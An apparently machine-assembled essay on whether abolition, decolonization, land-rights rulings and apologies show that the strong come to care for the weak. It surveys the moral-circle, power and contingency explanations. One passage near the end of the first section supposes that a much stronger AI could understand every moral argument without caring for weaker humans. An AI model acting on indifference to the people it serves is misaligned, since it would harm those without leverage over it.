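# Abolition, Decolonization, Apology and Restitution as Evidence that the Strong Come to Care for the Weak

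## The moral circle and four late extensions of it

Over the past 250 years, states with overwhelming power over other people have given some of it up. They abolished slavery, withdrew from most of their colonies, recognised some Indigenous land claims, and apologised or paid for some past wrongs. Philosophers and historians disagree about what this is evidence for. Some think it suggests that capable, reflective agents eventually come to care about those weaker than themselves, and a few hope the same will be true of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Critics attribute the changes to shifts in power or to luck, or object that they came too late for most of the people harmed.

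The end of British slavery shows why the record is hard to interpret. The Slavery Abolition Act of 28 August 1833 emancipated more than 800,000 enslaved Africans, according to Anson and Bennett's *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (2022). It also granted £20 million to their owners. The grant equalled 40% of government spending that year, according to Baker's *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (2024), and the freed people received nothing. Researchers at University College London have since documented awards to 46,000 slave-owners, according to their report to the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research.

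In the preamble to the act, which the Irish Statute Book's *Slavery Abolition Act 1833* preserves, Parliament declared it "just and expedient" to free the slaves and, in the same sentence, promised their owners "a reasonable Compensation". Edward Stanley, the Colonial Secretary, told the Commons that it would be unjust to take away a master's right to his slaves' labour and then refuse to pay him for it. He had first planned a loan of £15 million, which the freed people would repay out of their wages. The House refused to make them pay for their own release, so the loan became a gift and the British public had to pay for it. The radical journalist William Cobbett, by then an MP, thought compensation was incoherent because Parliament had no right to touch the slaves if they were property, and owed nothing for them if they were not. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that members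 voted 132 to 51 to include the sum in the bill. They may have acted from conscience, fear or a bargain with a strong lobby, and nobody can tell which from the vote alone.

### An expanding circle

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society treats as mattering for their own sake. An owner who fed his slaves only so they could cut more cane left them outside his circle. Moral-circle extension brings a formerly excluded group inside, in belief, law or practice.

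Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, find circles of social duty in Hierocles, a Stoic of the 2nd century, but they credit the idea that the circle grows to the historian W. E. H. Lecky, writing in 1869. Lecky was trying to explain why people in different ages judge the same thing, such as gladiators killing each other for sport, so differently. He answered that the ages share no single standard, only "a unity of tendency". In his account, benevolence begins with the family and widens to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity and finally animals. Because his claim is about direction, it is compatible with very long delays.

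Charles Darwin expressed a similar idea in *The Descent of Man* two years later. Radick's *Darwin on the Expanding Circle of Moral Regard* traces Darwin's passage to the 1950 UNESCO statement on race, and from there to Steven Pinker's 2011 bestseller *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. Radick warns against mistaking these repeated quotations for a lasting consensus.

The philosopher Peter Singer made the phrase famous in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), which takes Lecky's passage as its epigraph and gathers examples of how narrow the circle has been. Biblical law allowed the Israelites to buy slaves from surrounding nations and leave them to their sons, but forbade them to treat fellow Israelites that way. Many early English settlers in Australia regarded Aboriginal people as pests to hunt. Plato proposed extending the circle from the city to all Greeks: Greeks at war should stop enslaving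 other Greeks and razing their houses, and should do these things only to non-Greeks.

Singer argues that the moral circle widens mainly through reasoning, because people who have to justify what they do tend to reason past the limits of their own group. He would extend the circle to all sentient beings, meaning those that can feel pleasure or pain. In 1981 he judged that a fully universal standpoint was only beginning to win acceptance in ethical argument and was a long way from acceptance in practice. He expected the standards of rational, social beings anywhere, "whether on earth or in some remote galaxy", to tend toward impartiality, though he allowed that the constraints on that tendency could be much stronger or weaker than they are for humans.

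A circle is a crude picture, since most people care about others by degrees. Anthis and Paez therefore define expansion by comparison. A community's circle has expanded since some earlier date if beings who then received less than full moral consideration now receive more. The definition does not imply approval, so one can call a change an expansion and still think it a mistake. The 1833 Act was an expansion, though it left the enslaved short of full consideration. Parliament stopped treating them as property and declined to tax them for their freedom, but it gave them no claim for the labour their owners had taken.

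The same definition counts those added to the circle without subtracting those dropped in the same period, and circles do shrink. Some Roman philosophers included all animals in their discussions of natural rights, while modern philosophers favoured a narrower sphere of justice. The measured change also depends on whether one goes by what people profess or by what they choose. Anthis and Paez cite a survey in which 87% of American adults agreed that farmed animals feel pain roughly as humans do, yet about 99% of farmed animals in the United States live on factory farms. They conclude that in some societies the professed circle is growing while the circle implied by people's choices has narrowed.

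### Belief, law and practice

Belief, law and treatment can change decades apart, so the date given to an extension depends on which of them is being tracked. In *The Idea of Moral Progress*, Moody-Adams (1999) separates progress in belief, which she describes as a deeper grasp of moral concepts people already have, from progress in practices, where people build that understanding into their behaviour and institutions. Law should be treated as a separate stage between the two, because a statute can have little effect for years. *The dynamics of moral progress*, a reply to her, treats beliefs and institutions as too intertwined to separate cleanly, and identifies social and economic conditions as the main cause of change. This is a good reason not to assume that belief always changes first, but belief, law and treatment should still be dated separately.

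Britain abolished slavery in stages. In the Somerset case of 1772, the court gave enslaved people in Britain a right not to be forcibly removed from the country, but it did not emancipate them, as the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London points out (IALS, 2021). William Wilberforce first moved against the slave trade in Parliament in 1789, and Parliament outlawed the trade in 1807. An estimated 700,000 people were still enslaved in the British West Indies when that law came into force. The abolitionists had expected their conditions to improve once the supply of new captives stopped. By 1823 it was clear that they had not, and Thomas Fowell Buxton opened a new campaign in the Commons, predicting that slavery would end "though not speedily".

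Even after the Act of 1833 abolished slavery in law, compulsory labour continued. Under the Act's twelfth section, slavery was "utterly and for ever abolished" in the colonies from 1 August 1834, but the first two sections made every enslaved person aged six or over an "apprenticed labourer" from that day, owing services to whoever had been entitled to them before. Field workers could owe up to 45 hours a week, without pay, until 1840; other workers' apprenticeships were to end by 1838. Apprentices could leave sooner by buying a discharge at an appraised price. In the Hansard debate on compensation, one member feared that apprenticeship would prove "but another name for slavery". Apprenticeship ended in the British West Indies on 1 August 1838, 49 years after Wilberforce's motion and nearly five years after the Act.

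Other gaps between law and practice lasted longer. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 barred American states from denying the vote on grounds of race, but most Black citizens in the Deep South could not vote until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965. Law also sometimes changes before opinion does. In 1992 six of the seven judges on Australia's High Court recognised native title, a right to land arising from a people's occupation and law before colonisation, and the government of Western Australia fought the consequences of the ruling.

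How one dates an extension of the moral circle affects what one can infer from it. Someone who argues that moral insight leads history will naturally date it from when people first demanded it. But for a woman cutting cane in Jamaica, the date that mattered was when she could no longer be forced to do it.

### The four cases

The table lists the main dates for abolition, decolonization, land-rights rulings, and apologies and reparation. Reparation here means any measure meant to repair a wrong, including payment and the return of what was taken.

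| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| **Abolition, 1780s to 1888** | |
| 1787 | Campaigners in London found a society to end the slave trade |
| 1791–1804 | Enslaved people in French Saint-Domingue revolt and establish independent Haiti |
| 1807 | Britain outlaws its slave trade |
| 1833–1838 | Britain abolishes slavery in most of its colonies, then ends apprenticeship |
| 1848 | France abolishes colonial slavery for the second time, having restored it in 1802 |
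| 1865 | The United States abolishes slavery after the Civil War |
| 1888 | Brazil becomes the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery |
| **Decolonization, 1945 to the 1970s** | |
| 1945 | The founders of the United Nations write self-determination into its Charter |
| 1947 | India and Pakistan become independent of Britain |
| 1960 | Seventeen African countries become independent; the UN General Assembly calls for an end to colonialism |
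| 1962 | Algeria wins independence from France after more than seven years of war |
| 1975 | Angola and Mozambique become independent of Portugal |
| **Land-rights rulings, 1970s to now** | |
| 1973 | Six of seven judges on Canada's Supreme Court accept that Aboriginal title can exist in law, though the Nisga'a people lose their case |
| 1992 | Australia's High Court recognises native title |
| 2014 | Canada's Supreme Court for the first time declares Aboriginal title to a particular area |
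| **Apologies and reparation, 1980s to now** | |
| 1988 | The United States apologises for interning Japanese Americans in the Second World War and grants each survivor $20,000 |
| 2008 | Australia's prime minister apologises to the Stolen Generations, Indigenous people whom the authorities had taken from their families as children |
| 2013 | Britain expresses regret for torture in colonial Kenya and agrees to pay more than 5,000 survivors |
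| 2021 | Germany's foreign minister calls the killing of the Herero and Nama in 1904–1908 a genocide |

This list shows steady improvement partly because it includes only improvements and omits what happened between them. In the decades around Brazil's abolition, European governments seized most of Africa, citing the suppression of slavery among their reasons. Many of the countries that became free in 1960 had therefore lost their independence after Britain freed its slaves, so part of decolonization undid a fairly recent wrong. The four cases also differ in how much the strong gave up. Planters lost control of their workforce and empires lost whole territories, whereas a government can apologise without giving up either.

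Two terms help in judging how much the improvements were worth to the people concerned. Lag is the time between the start of a serious harm and the first effective protection or remedy. English planters were using enslaved Africans in Barbados by the 1630s, so the lag there was about two centuries. The Somerset judgment did not end it, because the judgment protected some people in Britain but no one on a Barbados plantation. Irreversible harm is loss that no later recognition can undo, such as deaths or the end of a people or language. The Herero and Nama whom German troops killed had been dead for over a century when Germany's foreign minister called the killings genocide, and only their descendants can now receive money or land.

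### What the dispute is about

Much of the argument is about what caused the four extensions. The convergence argument is that capable and reflective agents tend over time to reach the same, more inclusive moral views, and that the four cases are examples of this. The power explanation is that the strong extend rights when exclusion becomes too damaging to them or inclusion serves their interests. The contingency explanation is that each extension depended on particular movements, events and conditions that might not have occurred.

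The run-up to the 1833 Act contains evidence for each of them. British opinion moved a long way toward the abolitionists during the 1820s. Around 60,000 enslaved people rose in Jamaica over the winter of 1831–2, and after reports of the brutal suppression reached London, members called for immediate emancipation to avoid more bloodshed and civil war. The election of 1832 was the first under a reformed system that had eliminated most of the "rotten boroughs", the tiny constituencies where planters had placed their allies. Baker reports that voters elected more than 200 candidates pledged to immediate abolition. Because all of this happened within a few years, one case is unlikely to settle the matter, however well documented it is.

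A separate dispute is whether the extensions came in time for the people harmed. The answer does not depend on motive, because sincere reformers could have acted after most of the victims had died, and a self-interested government could have acted early enough to save many of them.

The last question is whether the same causes would operate in an AI much stronger than its makers. If revolt and the cost of repression were the main causes, humans would need similar leverage over the AI. If reasoning was the main cause, a better reasoner might be expected to extend its concern at least as far as people have. But Singer's prediction was about beings that are social as well as rational, and an AI need not share the evolutionary history that made humans social. According to the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with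 almost any final goal. If that is right, an AI could understand every argument the abolitionists made without wanting to act on any of them.

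## The case that societies learn moral truths

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2015), in *A liberal realist answer to debunking skeptics*, thinks slavery, torture and conquest declined because societies gradually found out that these practices are wrong. Agreement among astronomers can be explained in much the same way. Astronomers in Japan, Egypt and Venezuela give the same age for the Earth, and the obvious explanation is that they have found out roughly how old it is. Huemer's is an ambitious version of the convergence argument because it explains moral agreement by the truth of what people came to agree on.

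Huemer defends moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone believes or wants, and that we can know some of them. His opponents offer debunking explanations, which account for a moral belief without assuming it is true. For example, people may feel a strong duty to their own children because ancestors who felt it left more surviving offspring, which would have happened whether or not the duty was real. If all moral beliefs arose this way, we would have little reason to trust them. Huemer accepts that many did, but he needs only some to have a better source. He looks for these among the beliefs whose spread debunkers find hard to explain.

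### Huemer's argument

Huemer calls these beliefs liberalism, in a sense much broader than a party programme. A liberal in this sense recognises people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. He lists changes that fit this outlook. The murder rate in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Over 400 years, most of the world abolished judicial torture. Aristotle endorsed waging war to capture slaves, but slavery is now illegal in every country. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half are now. Women began to gain the vote in large numbers around 1920.

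Huemer makes his boldest claim about empire. For most of history people admired conquerors, yet in the 20th century the British and French empires broke up, in some places after bloody wars and in others, such as India, after non-violent protest. In the manuscript of *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer asks why the peoples whom Genghis Khan conquered never thought of holding sit-ins. He supposes that a Gandhi in Khan's time would most likely have been executed at once. In his view, Britain had the power to defend its empire and lost it because "to a much greater degree than earlier conquerors – the British had a conscience". The thought experiment makes it plausible that British rulers were more restrained than Mongol ones, but establishing that they left because of this restraint, or that they had the means to stay, would require evidence from the history of decolonization.

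Huemer then argues that the usual debunking explanations cannot account for the whole pattern. Genes change too slowly to explain, for example, the end of legal segregation in the United States in the 1960s, which no one attributes to segregationists having fewer children. He considers a gene that makes people more liberal when they are comfortable, but objects that aristocrats were comfortable and were the oppressors. Culture can change fast enough, but appealing to it does not explain why so many cultures changed in this direction. Local causes do not explain this either. Lincoln freed most American slaves partly to win a war, but slavery ended everywhere else too, and it seems unlikely that every country had its own local reason to end it by coincidence. Explaining women's suffrage and the end of torture this way would require further coincidences.

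His own explanation starts from the assumption that reason gives people some access to moral truths, as it does to mathematical ones, though emotion and upbringing badly distort what they see. Some people are a little less biased than their neighbours and notice some of their society's errors. They rarely get far ahead. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but would not tolerate atheists. Huemer expects such reformers to win more often than they lose, because they reason better than their opponents and tend to hold influential positions. The next generation starts from where they stopped. Applied to slavery, the explanation runs:

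1. Human moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. So it was probable that people would in time come to see slavery as seriously unjust.
4. People tend to abolish practices that they generally regard as seriously unjust.
5. So it was probable that people would in time abolish slavery.

For Huemer, the injustice of slavery explains abolition by making it predictable, given the two generalisations about human beings in steps 1 and 4. This explanation doesn't require injustice to cause anything, so he can allow that moral facts have no physical effects. Step 4 deserves as much attention as step 1, because people can see that a practice is unjust and still keep it going for the money.

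### Giving reasons to other people

Singer gives a more specific account of how beliefs improve, in which people widen the circle of moral concern because they have to justify themselves to others. A reason that others could accept has to count their interests as well as one's own, and once people argue this way, it becomes hard to say why the argument should stop at the edge of the group. In a passage that Animal Ethics' *Peter Singer on the Expanding Circle* (2004) reproduces, Singer says that restricting equal consideration to our own species is as arbitrary as restricting it to our own race.

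Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, sets out the inference in three steps: we should respect the interests of people in our tribe; there is no morally relevant difference between them and outsiders; so we should respect the interests of outsiders too. Huemer objects that the second step is not a truth of logic. He thinks that seeing it is true takes moral intuition of the kind that realists believe in.

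Hopster answers that the demand for consistency can explain much of the expansion of moral concern. He borrows the example of a dog owner who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat, until a vegetarian friend asks her what the difference is. She will probably change her mind about the meat, but she could instead find a difference or stop condemning dog fights. Hopster concedes that consistency can make people less inclusive as well as more. Defenders of slavery met the demand for consistency by claiming that Africans were inferior. Singer's mechanism therefore explains why people feel they must answer a challenge, but not why they so often answered by extending moral concern to others.

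If concern widens because people must justify themselves to others, it should widen most slowly where the strong never have to listen to the weak. In his 2011 preface, Singer cites the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who in 1944 credited mobility, communication and public discussion with weakening racist attitudes in parts of the United States. Singer wondered what effect the internet would have, and called it an experiment already under way. By then he had also become more open to the idea of objective truth in ethics.

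### Connected trends

Much of Huemer's case rests on the improbability of so many separate changes going the same way. Hopster replies that the changes were connected. Slavery was usually a racist practice, so opposition to one encouraged opposition to the other, and decolonization helped to spread democracy. Societies also influenced each other, as when the American Revolution set a precedent for the French one and India's independence movement inspired many others. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 together at the United Nations, just after a war that had shown them the consequences of disregarding those rights.

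This considerably weakens the evidence from "nearly every country", because a hundred countries that copied one another did not make a hundred independent discoveries. It does not refute Huemer, though, since people can learn truths from others, as most people did with the age of the Earth. Hopster also admits that mutual influence explains why the trends shared a direction, but not why they took that particular one. He attributes that to causes that many societies had in common: industry and wage labour (which offered a workable alternative to slavery), rising wealth and education, and the experience of Nazi rule. The Nazi example is awkward for a theory of moral learning, because if the outcome of the Second World War pushed Europe toward liberal values, the direction depended partly on who won.

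Hopster also thinks the trend is less robust than it looks, partly because people choose the examples with hindsight and from a Western perspective. Liberal democracies have moved strongly toward more regulation and redistribution in recent decades, but Huemer himself, in *Debunking leftward progress* (2018), denies that this shows either is objectively good. He argues that these trends differ from the older ones in important ways. They may, but his position still implies that a steady movement of opinion can have causes other than truth, so each of the older trends needs its own defence.

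### Self-interest and empathy

The most direct rival explanation is that people like being treated well, which does not require anyone to perceive a moral truth. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, starts with nomadic foragers, who in every observed case refuse to let one man give orders to another. On his account, early humans overthrew their dominant males out of self-interest. Agriculture later brought back hierarchy, because large armies could destroy or absorb egalitarian bands. He sees modern liberalization as partly a return to the older arrangement, as majorities regain enough power to protect themselves.

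Cofnas can also explain why the convergence has been weak on the treatment of foreigners. Societies increasingly agree that all their own members deserve protection, but none treats foreigners as equals. The United States spends less than 1% of its federal budget on foreign aid, and in a 2017 survey of likely American voters 57% thought it spent too much and 6% too little. If people had been discovering the equal worth of all human beings, one might expect them to show more concern for foreigners, whereas people who were securing their own rights would have had less reason to do so.

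Cofnas gives the example of Bett, an enslaved woman later known as Elizabeth Freeman. In 1780 she heard a public reading of the Massachusetts Constitution, which declared that all men were born free and equal, so she sued for her freedom and won. Cofnas asks why the colonists had left the slaves out if they had recognised a moral truth when they claimed their own rights. Huemer can reply that he expects reformers to be only slightly ahead of their time. Freeman had an obvious interest in suing, but the court's agreement with her needs explaining. Cofnas presumes that a strong abolitionist movement had already made the court receptive, and that movement included many people who had nothing to gain from her release.

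For such people, Cofnas relies on empathy. Abolitionists circulated drawings of the conditions on slave ships, and Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to awaken sympathy for enslaved Africans. Cofnas argues that as societies grow safer, people become more sensitive to violence and find it easier to feel for others. He treats empathy as a product of natural selection, which favoured animals that helped their kin and those likely to help them in return. That origin may well undercut Huemer's inference to moral truth, but it matters less to the weak, who would benefit from a powerful person's sympathy wherever it came from.

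Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts most of this story but draws a different conclusion. He agrees that Cofnas has answered Huemer if moral truths are taken to be facts independent of anyone's interests. But some philosophers, going back to Thomas Hobbes, hold that moral truths are truths about what it is rational for people to do given their own ends, a view Arvan calls Enlightened Self-Interest Realism. On this view, self-interest leads people toward moral truth, and the convergence Cofnas describes is evidence for the view. David Gauthier, for instance, argued that people competing for scarce goods do best under terms that everyone could freely accept, and that others will freely accept only fair terms. In Arvan's own version, a prudent person avoids wrongdoing because nobody knows what their future selves will need and wrongdoing often ends in disaster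 for the wrongdoer.

This is hard to apply to the strong. Arvan argues that oppression is against the oppressor's long-term interest because the oppressed eventually revolt, though he admits that kings, tyrants and slaveholders may gain from it over their own lifetimes. A slaveholder who expects to die rich before any revolt has little reason to change, unless he already cares about his slaves or his descendants. Arvan may have saved a kind of moral realism, but it promises least to people who cannot revolt at all, and they are the ones who most need protection, because the argument from unrest does not apply to their oppressors.

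### Contingent causes

A later critic, Leffler (2023), accepts in *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress* that moral progress has happened and that it consisted in moving toward the values Huemer names. He objects only to explaining it by "non-natural" moral truths, meaning truths that are independent of our minds, have no effects and can be known only through rational intuition. He argues that our moral attitudes owe a great deal to imitation, group loyalty, emotion and public display. He calls these influences contingent, meaning that they do not reliably lead people to such truths.

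He then presents a dilemma. If there is no connection between these influences and the non-natural truths, we would need extraordinary luck for our beliefs to match those truths. If there is a connection, the realist has to explain it, and Leffler thinks any such explanation will be worse than its competitors by the ordinary standards of social science. He compares it with the hypothesis that trade makes countries think better of one another and so makes them more peaceful. We can use that hypothesis to predict where there will be more peace, but we can't use Huemer's theory to predict when or where reformers will discover a given truth, or to distinguish a discovery from a popular mistake.

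Huemer could reply that scientific beliefs also spread through imitation and prestige, and we still trust them. Leffler answers that we can check beliefs about the physical world by looking. A person who mistakes the wind at midnight for a ghost can investigate, but has no comparable way to check an intuition about a fact that has no effects. This is a serious problem for Huemer's theory of knowledge, but it leaves much of the convergence argument intact. Leffler allows that the badness of slavery may help explain its abolition, if that badness is grounded in something like human attitudes. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer likewise defends a moderate version of the view that moral history has a direction. He attributes that direction to cultural evolution and denies that realism can account for it.

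### Hanson's tests

In *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson treats Huemer's claim as a hypothesis about learning and derives three predictions from it. Moral beliefs should change fastest when people are getting the most relevant information. Societies that know of each other's views should learn from one another, so moral learning should be worldwide and cannot explain much of the difference between countries at any one time. The beliefs of rational learners should follow a random walk, without a steady trend.

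The last of these follows from a rule of probability. If *p* is a rational person's confidence in a claim, then

E[*p* tomorrow | what she knows today] = *p* today.

A person's confidence in a claim should already match the confidence she expects to have later. Someone who is 60% confident might think new evidence is equally likely to raise her to 80% or lower her to 40%, which still averages 60%. If she expected to end up at 80%, she should be at 80% already. Hanson points out that the historical trends are steady, which this rule would not lead us to expect.

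The objection is weaker than it looks, because the rule constrains only what learners can foresee about their own beliefs. If slavery is wrong, an observer who already knows this should expect other people to grow more confident of it as they gather evidence, and with hindsight we are in that observer's position. The people Huemer describes are also far from ideal reasoners. He thinks they conform and can move only a short distance from their neighbours' views, which would produce slow and steady change.

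Hanson's rival explanation is harder to answer. He reports that one of the two main factors by which national values differ is closely correlated with national wealth. Nations have more of it the richer they are, and it rises as they grow richer, with a sudden jump when wealth jumps. He concludes that wealth causes most of the changes Huemer wants to explain. Huemer's point about illiberal aristocrats does not refute this, because what is true of rich societies is often false of rich individuals. For example, rich people save more than poor people in the same country, but rich countries do not save more than poor ones.

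Survey evidence supports much of Hanson's description. *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, Charlie Blunden's post on the Blog of the APA, summarises four decades of the World Values Survey, which covers almost 100 countries. Support for freedom of choice, equal opportunity and tolerance rose in nearly all of them. It remains about three times as high in Sweden as in Nigeria, and wealth, education and access to information predict it better than religion or region. Countries can evidently move in the same direction without becoming much more alike, which is why Hanson speaks of change and not convergence.

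Blunden also reports a possible answer from the philosopher Nicholas Smyth. Security, schooling and contact with other people help societies discover truths in science and mathematics, so perhaps they help with moral truths too. If so, wealth and truth are not competing explanations, and the correlation is not evidence for one over the other. A long economic decline might provide such evidence, because values that depended directly on comfort should weaken as comfort declined. A moral truth that people had really learned should last about as well as their belief in germs, which they do not lose when they become poor.

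### What the convergence argument predicts

The dispute over realism may never be settled, but the convergence argument also has implications for how powerful states behave, which historians can check. The behaviour should be common enough to appear across the four cases, since almost any theory allows for a few unusually selfless or cynical actors.

If moral conviction moves the strong, we should expect them to give up things they would have preferred to keep, knowing that they will be worse off. The relevant measure is the net loss to the people who made the decision, after any compensation they received and any new profits they expected. A parliament that frees slaves at the expense of taxpayers who had no say loses little itself. Giving up a territory that had become a financial burden is also weak evidence of moral conviction.

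If societies learn moral truths, the strong should also act without pressure. They should often reform while they can still hold on without too much difficulty, before a revolt, a war or a rival power makes that harder. The dates of reforms and private records of what ministers feared are useful evidence here. Huemer's remark about the British conscience implies that Britain gave up colonies it could have kept. If the strong regularly made concessions after repression became harder, and stopped when it became easier again, that would count against him.

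Finally, if societies learn moral truths, the strong should come to care even for groups that have no leverage. The philosopher Peter Railton expected societies to take in the interests of groups "capable of some degree of mobilization", as Cofnas reports. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell replied that concern has also grown for groups that cannot threaten anyone, including animals. Small Indigenous peoples are a good human test, because they have few votes and no army, and other people often want their land. If moral learning extends to them, courts and governments should return land that is worth something to its current holders, and should keep doing so when the claims become expensive.

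## The case that rights follow power and interest

According to the power explanation, rights can expand without anyone's moral beliefs improving. Its best-known statement is from Frederick Douglass's *West India Emancipation*, a speech he gave in New York State in August 1857: "Power concedes nothing without a demand." Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, told his audience that tyrants go as far as their victims let them, and that injustice continues until people resist it "with either words or blows, or with both".

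Douglass is kinder to the British in the rest of the speech than that sentence suggests. He was celebrating emancipation in the West Indies, and a friend had objected that Black Americans should stop celebrating the deeds of a race that despised them. Douglass answered that the British government had acted mainly from philanthropy, but that the slaves deserved part of the credit. He said their outbreaks kept the planters in constant alarm and made a standing army necessary, and that Wilberforce, though a man of peace, used the danger to strengthen his case in Parliament. Douglass told those who thought revolts set the cause back that Virginia had never been nearer to emancipation than during Nat Turner's revolt. But Virginia kept slavery until the Civil War, so a frightened government may also choose repression.

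Douglass thought a demand was necessary, but conscience could also play a part. If words count as a demand, he and Singer could agree on much, since Singer also thinks people widen their concern when others make them justify themselves.

Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique who joined the Algerian independence movement, argued in *The Wretched of the Earth* (1961) that colonialism could not reason and would yield only to greater violence. He thought starving peasants understood colonialism better than educated nationalists did, because they could see that it was "simply a question of relative strength". He denied that decolonization could ever result from "a friendly understanding".

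The colonial powers were far better armed, so Fanon had to explain how the colonised could win. He pointed to Spain, where guerrillas forced Napoleon to retreat although he had 400,000 men there in 1810. Rebels can win without destroying an army if they make it too expensive for the army to stay. By the 1950s, Fanon argued, Europe's manufacturers needed the colonies as markets. People in a war zone buy little and garrisons cost money, so business would turn against a policy of pure force. He explained negotiated independence in the same way. Moderate leaders disowned rebels such as the Mau Mau in Kenya, then offered themselves to the government as the people who could stop the killing. If he was right, Huemer's contrast between the British and Genghis Khan is weaker evidence than it seems, because a government may bargain with peaceful protesters to avoid fighting violent ones.

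Historians can check Fanon's claim about costs. His opening claim that decolonization is "always a violent phenomenon" is less useful, because he extends it to cocktail parties and the new names of sports clubs, which makes it too broad to refute.

### *Brown* and the Cold War

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the US Supreme Court ended compulsory racial segregation in state schools. Black Americans had been challenging segregated schools for a hundred years, but courts had at most ordered states to make the separate schools equal. In *Brown v. Board of Education and the Interest-Convergence Dilemma* (1980), Derrick Bell, a Harvard law professor who had argued desegregation cases, asked why the Court changed its position when it did. He proposed that courts accommodate Black people's interest in equality only when it converges with the interests of whites, and that they refuse any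 remedy that threatens the higher status of middle- and upper-class whites, however much harm Black people have suffered.

Bell named three white interests behind *Brown*. The decision would help the United States compete with Communist countries for the loyalty of newly independent nations. It would reassure Black Americans, many of whom had fought in the Second World War and come home to discrimination and violent attacks. It would also help the South to industrialise. Bell agreed that some whites opposed segregation simply because it was wrong, but he thought there were too few of them to end it, as there had been too few to end slavery.

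Bell admitted that these points might look like thin proof. Mary Dudziak (1988), in *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative*, looked for better evidence in the State Department's files and found American diplomats reporting anxiously on foreign press coverage. In December 1946 a paper in Fiji described the lynching of four Black people in Georgia, and the American consul considered how to raise the matter with the editor. The embassy in London had received 302 protests by mid-January 1947 after a Mississippi court sentenced two Black fourteen-year-olds to death for murdering their white employer. In December 1952 the Justice Department filed a brief supporting the Black families in *Brown*, quoting Secretary of State Dean Acheson at length on the growing damage discrimination was doing to foreign relations. When the Court ruled for the families, the Voice of America broadcast the news to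 Eastern Europe within an hour.

Lawyers use whatever arguments might win, so the brief alone is weak evidence of motive. The dispatches are better evidence because officials wrote them to one another before the case reached the Court. Dudziak claims only that foreign policy was one important motive for the Truman administration, alongside moral concern and domestic politics. She does not claim that it decided the judges' votes, and their opinion contains no explicit Cold War argument. Foreign opinion did not always prevail. Mississippi's governor, who had less reason than Acheson to care what people in London thought, refused clemency to the two boys.

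The aftermath of *Brown* fits Bell's thesis rather well. A government concerned about its image needed a good ruling more than integrated schools. In 1955 the Court allowed the states to delay, and at the end of the decade the Deep South had not begun even token desegregation. The federal government did intervene in 1957, when Arkansas openly defied the courts over a high school in Little Rock. But Dudziak (1997) points out in *The Little Rock Crisis and Foreign Affairs* that formal equality was enough for Cold War purposes. Bell saw the interests diverging again by the 1970s, as when the Court limited judges' power to combine mostly Black city schools with mostly white suburban ones. However, sincere judges facing strong white resistance could have produced the same history. Bell himself recalled winning cases before hostile judges because the school boards had shown the court so little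 respect.

### Why the strong would share power

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000) ask why European elites under threat gave the vote to poorer men, who could then tax them. The elites might have preferred to hand out money and keep their power.

In their model, a rich minority rules a poor majority. With probability *q* in any year, the poor are able to seize the country's wealth, though they would destroy part of it in the process. In other years a revolution would gain them nothing. The rich see which kind of year it is, then either extend the vote permanently or keep power and decide how much to pay the poor. The poor then choose whether to revolt. Because the rich would lose everything in a revolution, they will do whatever it takes to prevent one.

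Money may not be enough, because the rich will stop paying once the danger has passed, and the poor know this. Let *T* be the largest net transfer that taxation can give each poor person in a year. Democracy pays *T* every year. The rich, if they stay in power, will pay it now and then only in later dangerous years. By accepting money instead of the vote, a poor person therefore loses, in expectation,

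β(1 − *q*)*T* / (1 − β),

where β is the value today of receiving 1 next year. If β is 0.9 and only one year in ten is dangerous, the loss is 8.1 times *T*, which could easily make revolution look better than the promise. The rich then extend the vote, because the poor will keep it when the streets are quiet. If eight years in ten are dangerous, the loss is only 1.8 times *T*, and payments may keep the peace.

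Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a permanently well-organised working class is less likely to win the vote, because it can keep forcing the rich to pay without it. They apply this to Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party and introduced a welfare state, while Britain and France extended the franchise. The comparison depends on how one classifies Germany, since men over 25 could vote there from 1870. Acemoglu and Robinson discount this because landlords controlled rural voting and the parliament could not appoint ministers.

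The British evidence fits this case more easily. When the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced electoral reform in 1831, he said he was acting "to prevent the necessity of revolution". He was speaking to men of property and had good reason to frighten them, so his words alone do not prove that he believed this. The timing of later reform is better evidence. Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote in the 1850s, but the Commons saw no need and was largely hostile. Parliament passed a much larger reform in 1867, after a sharp economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park.

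The threat of revolution may also prompt reform when the unrest is abroad. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany, reforms followed in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), written for the prize Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson, finds strong evidence that democratic reforms follow temporary economic downturns and are more likely after mass mobilisation. It also credits Acemoglu and Robinson's work with weakening the theory that development eventually brings democracy, which makes it harder to extend Hanson's point about wealth from people's values to their institutions.

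Acemoglu and Robinson consider whether the elite's values had simply changed. They object that Rousseau's and Paine's ideas had spread across Europe by the early 19th century, yet Sweden and Germany democratised long after Britain and France. They make an exception for British women's suffrage, which they credit mostly to changed attitudes. Suffragettes cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations, but they posed no serious threat of revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson add that women's suffrage had little effect on redistribution from rich to poor. Male voters still had to share their power, so the case at least partly supports the convergence argument.

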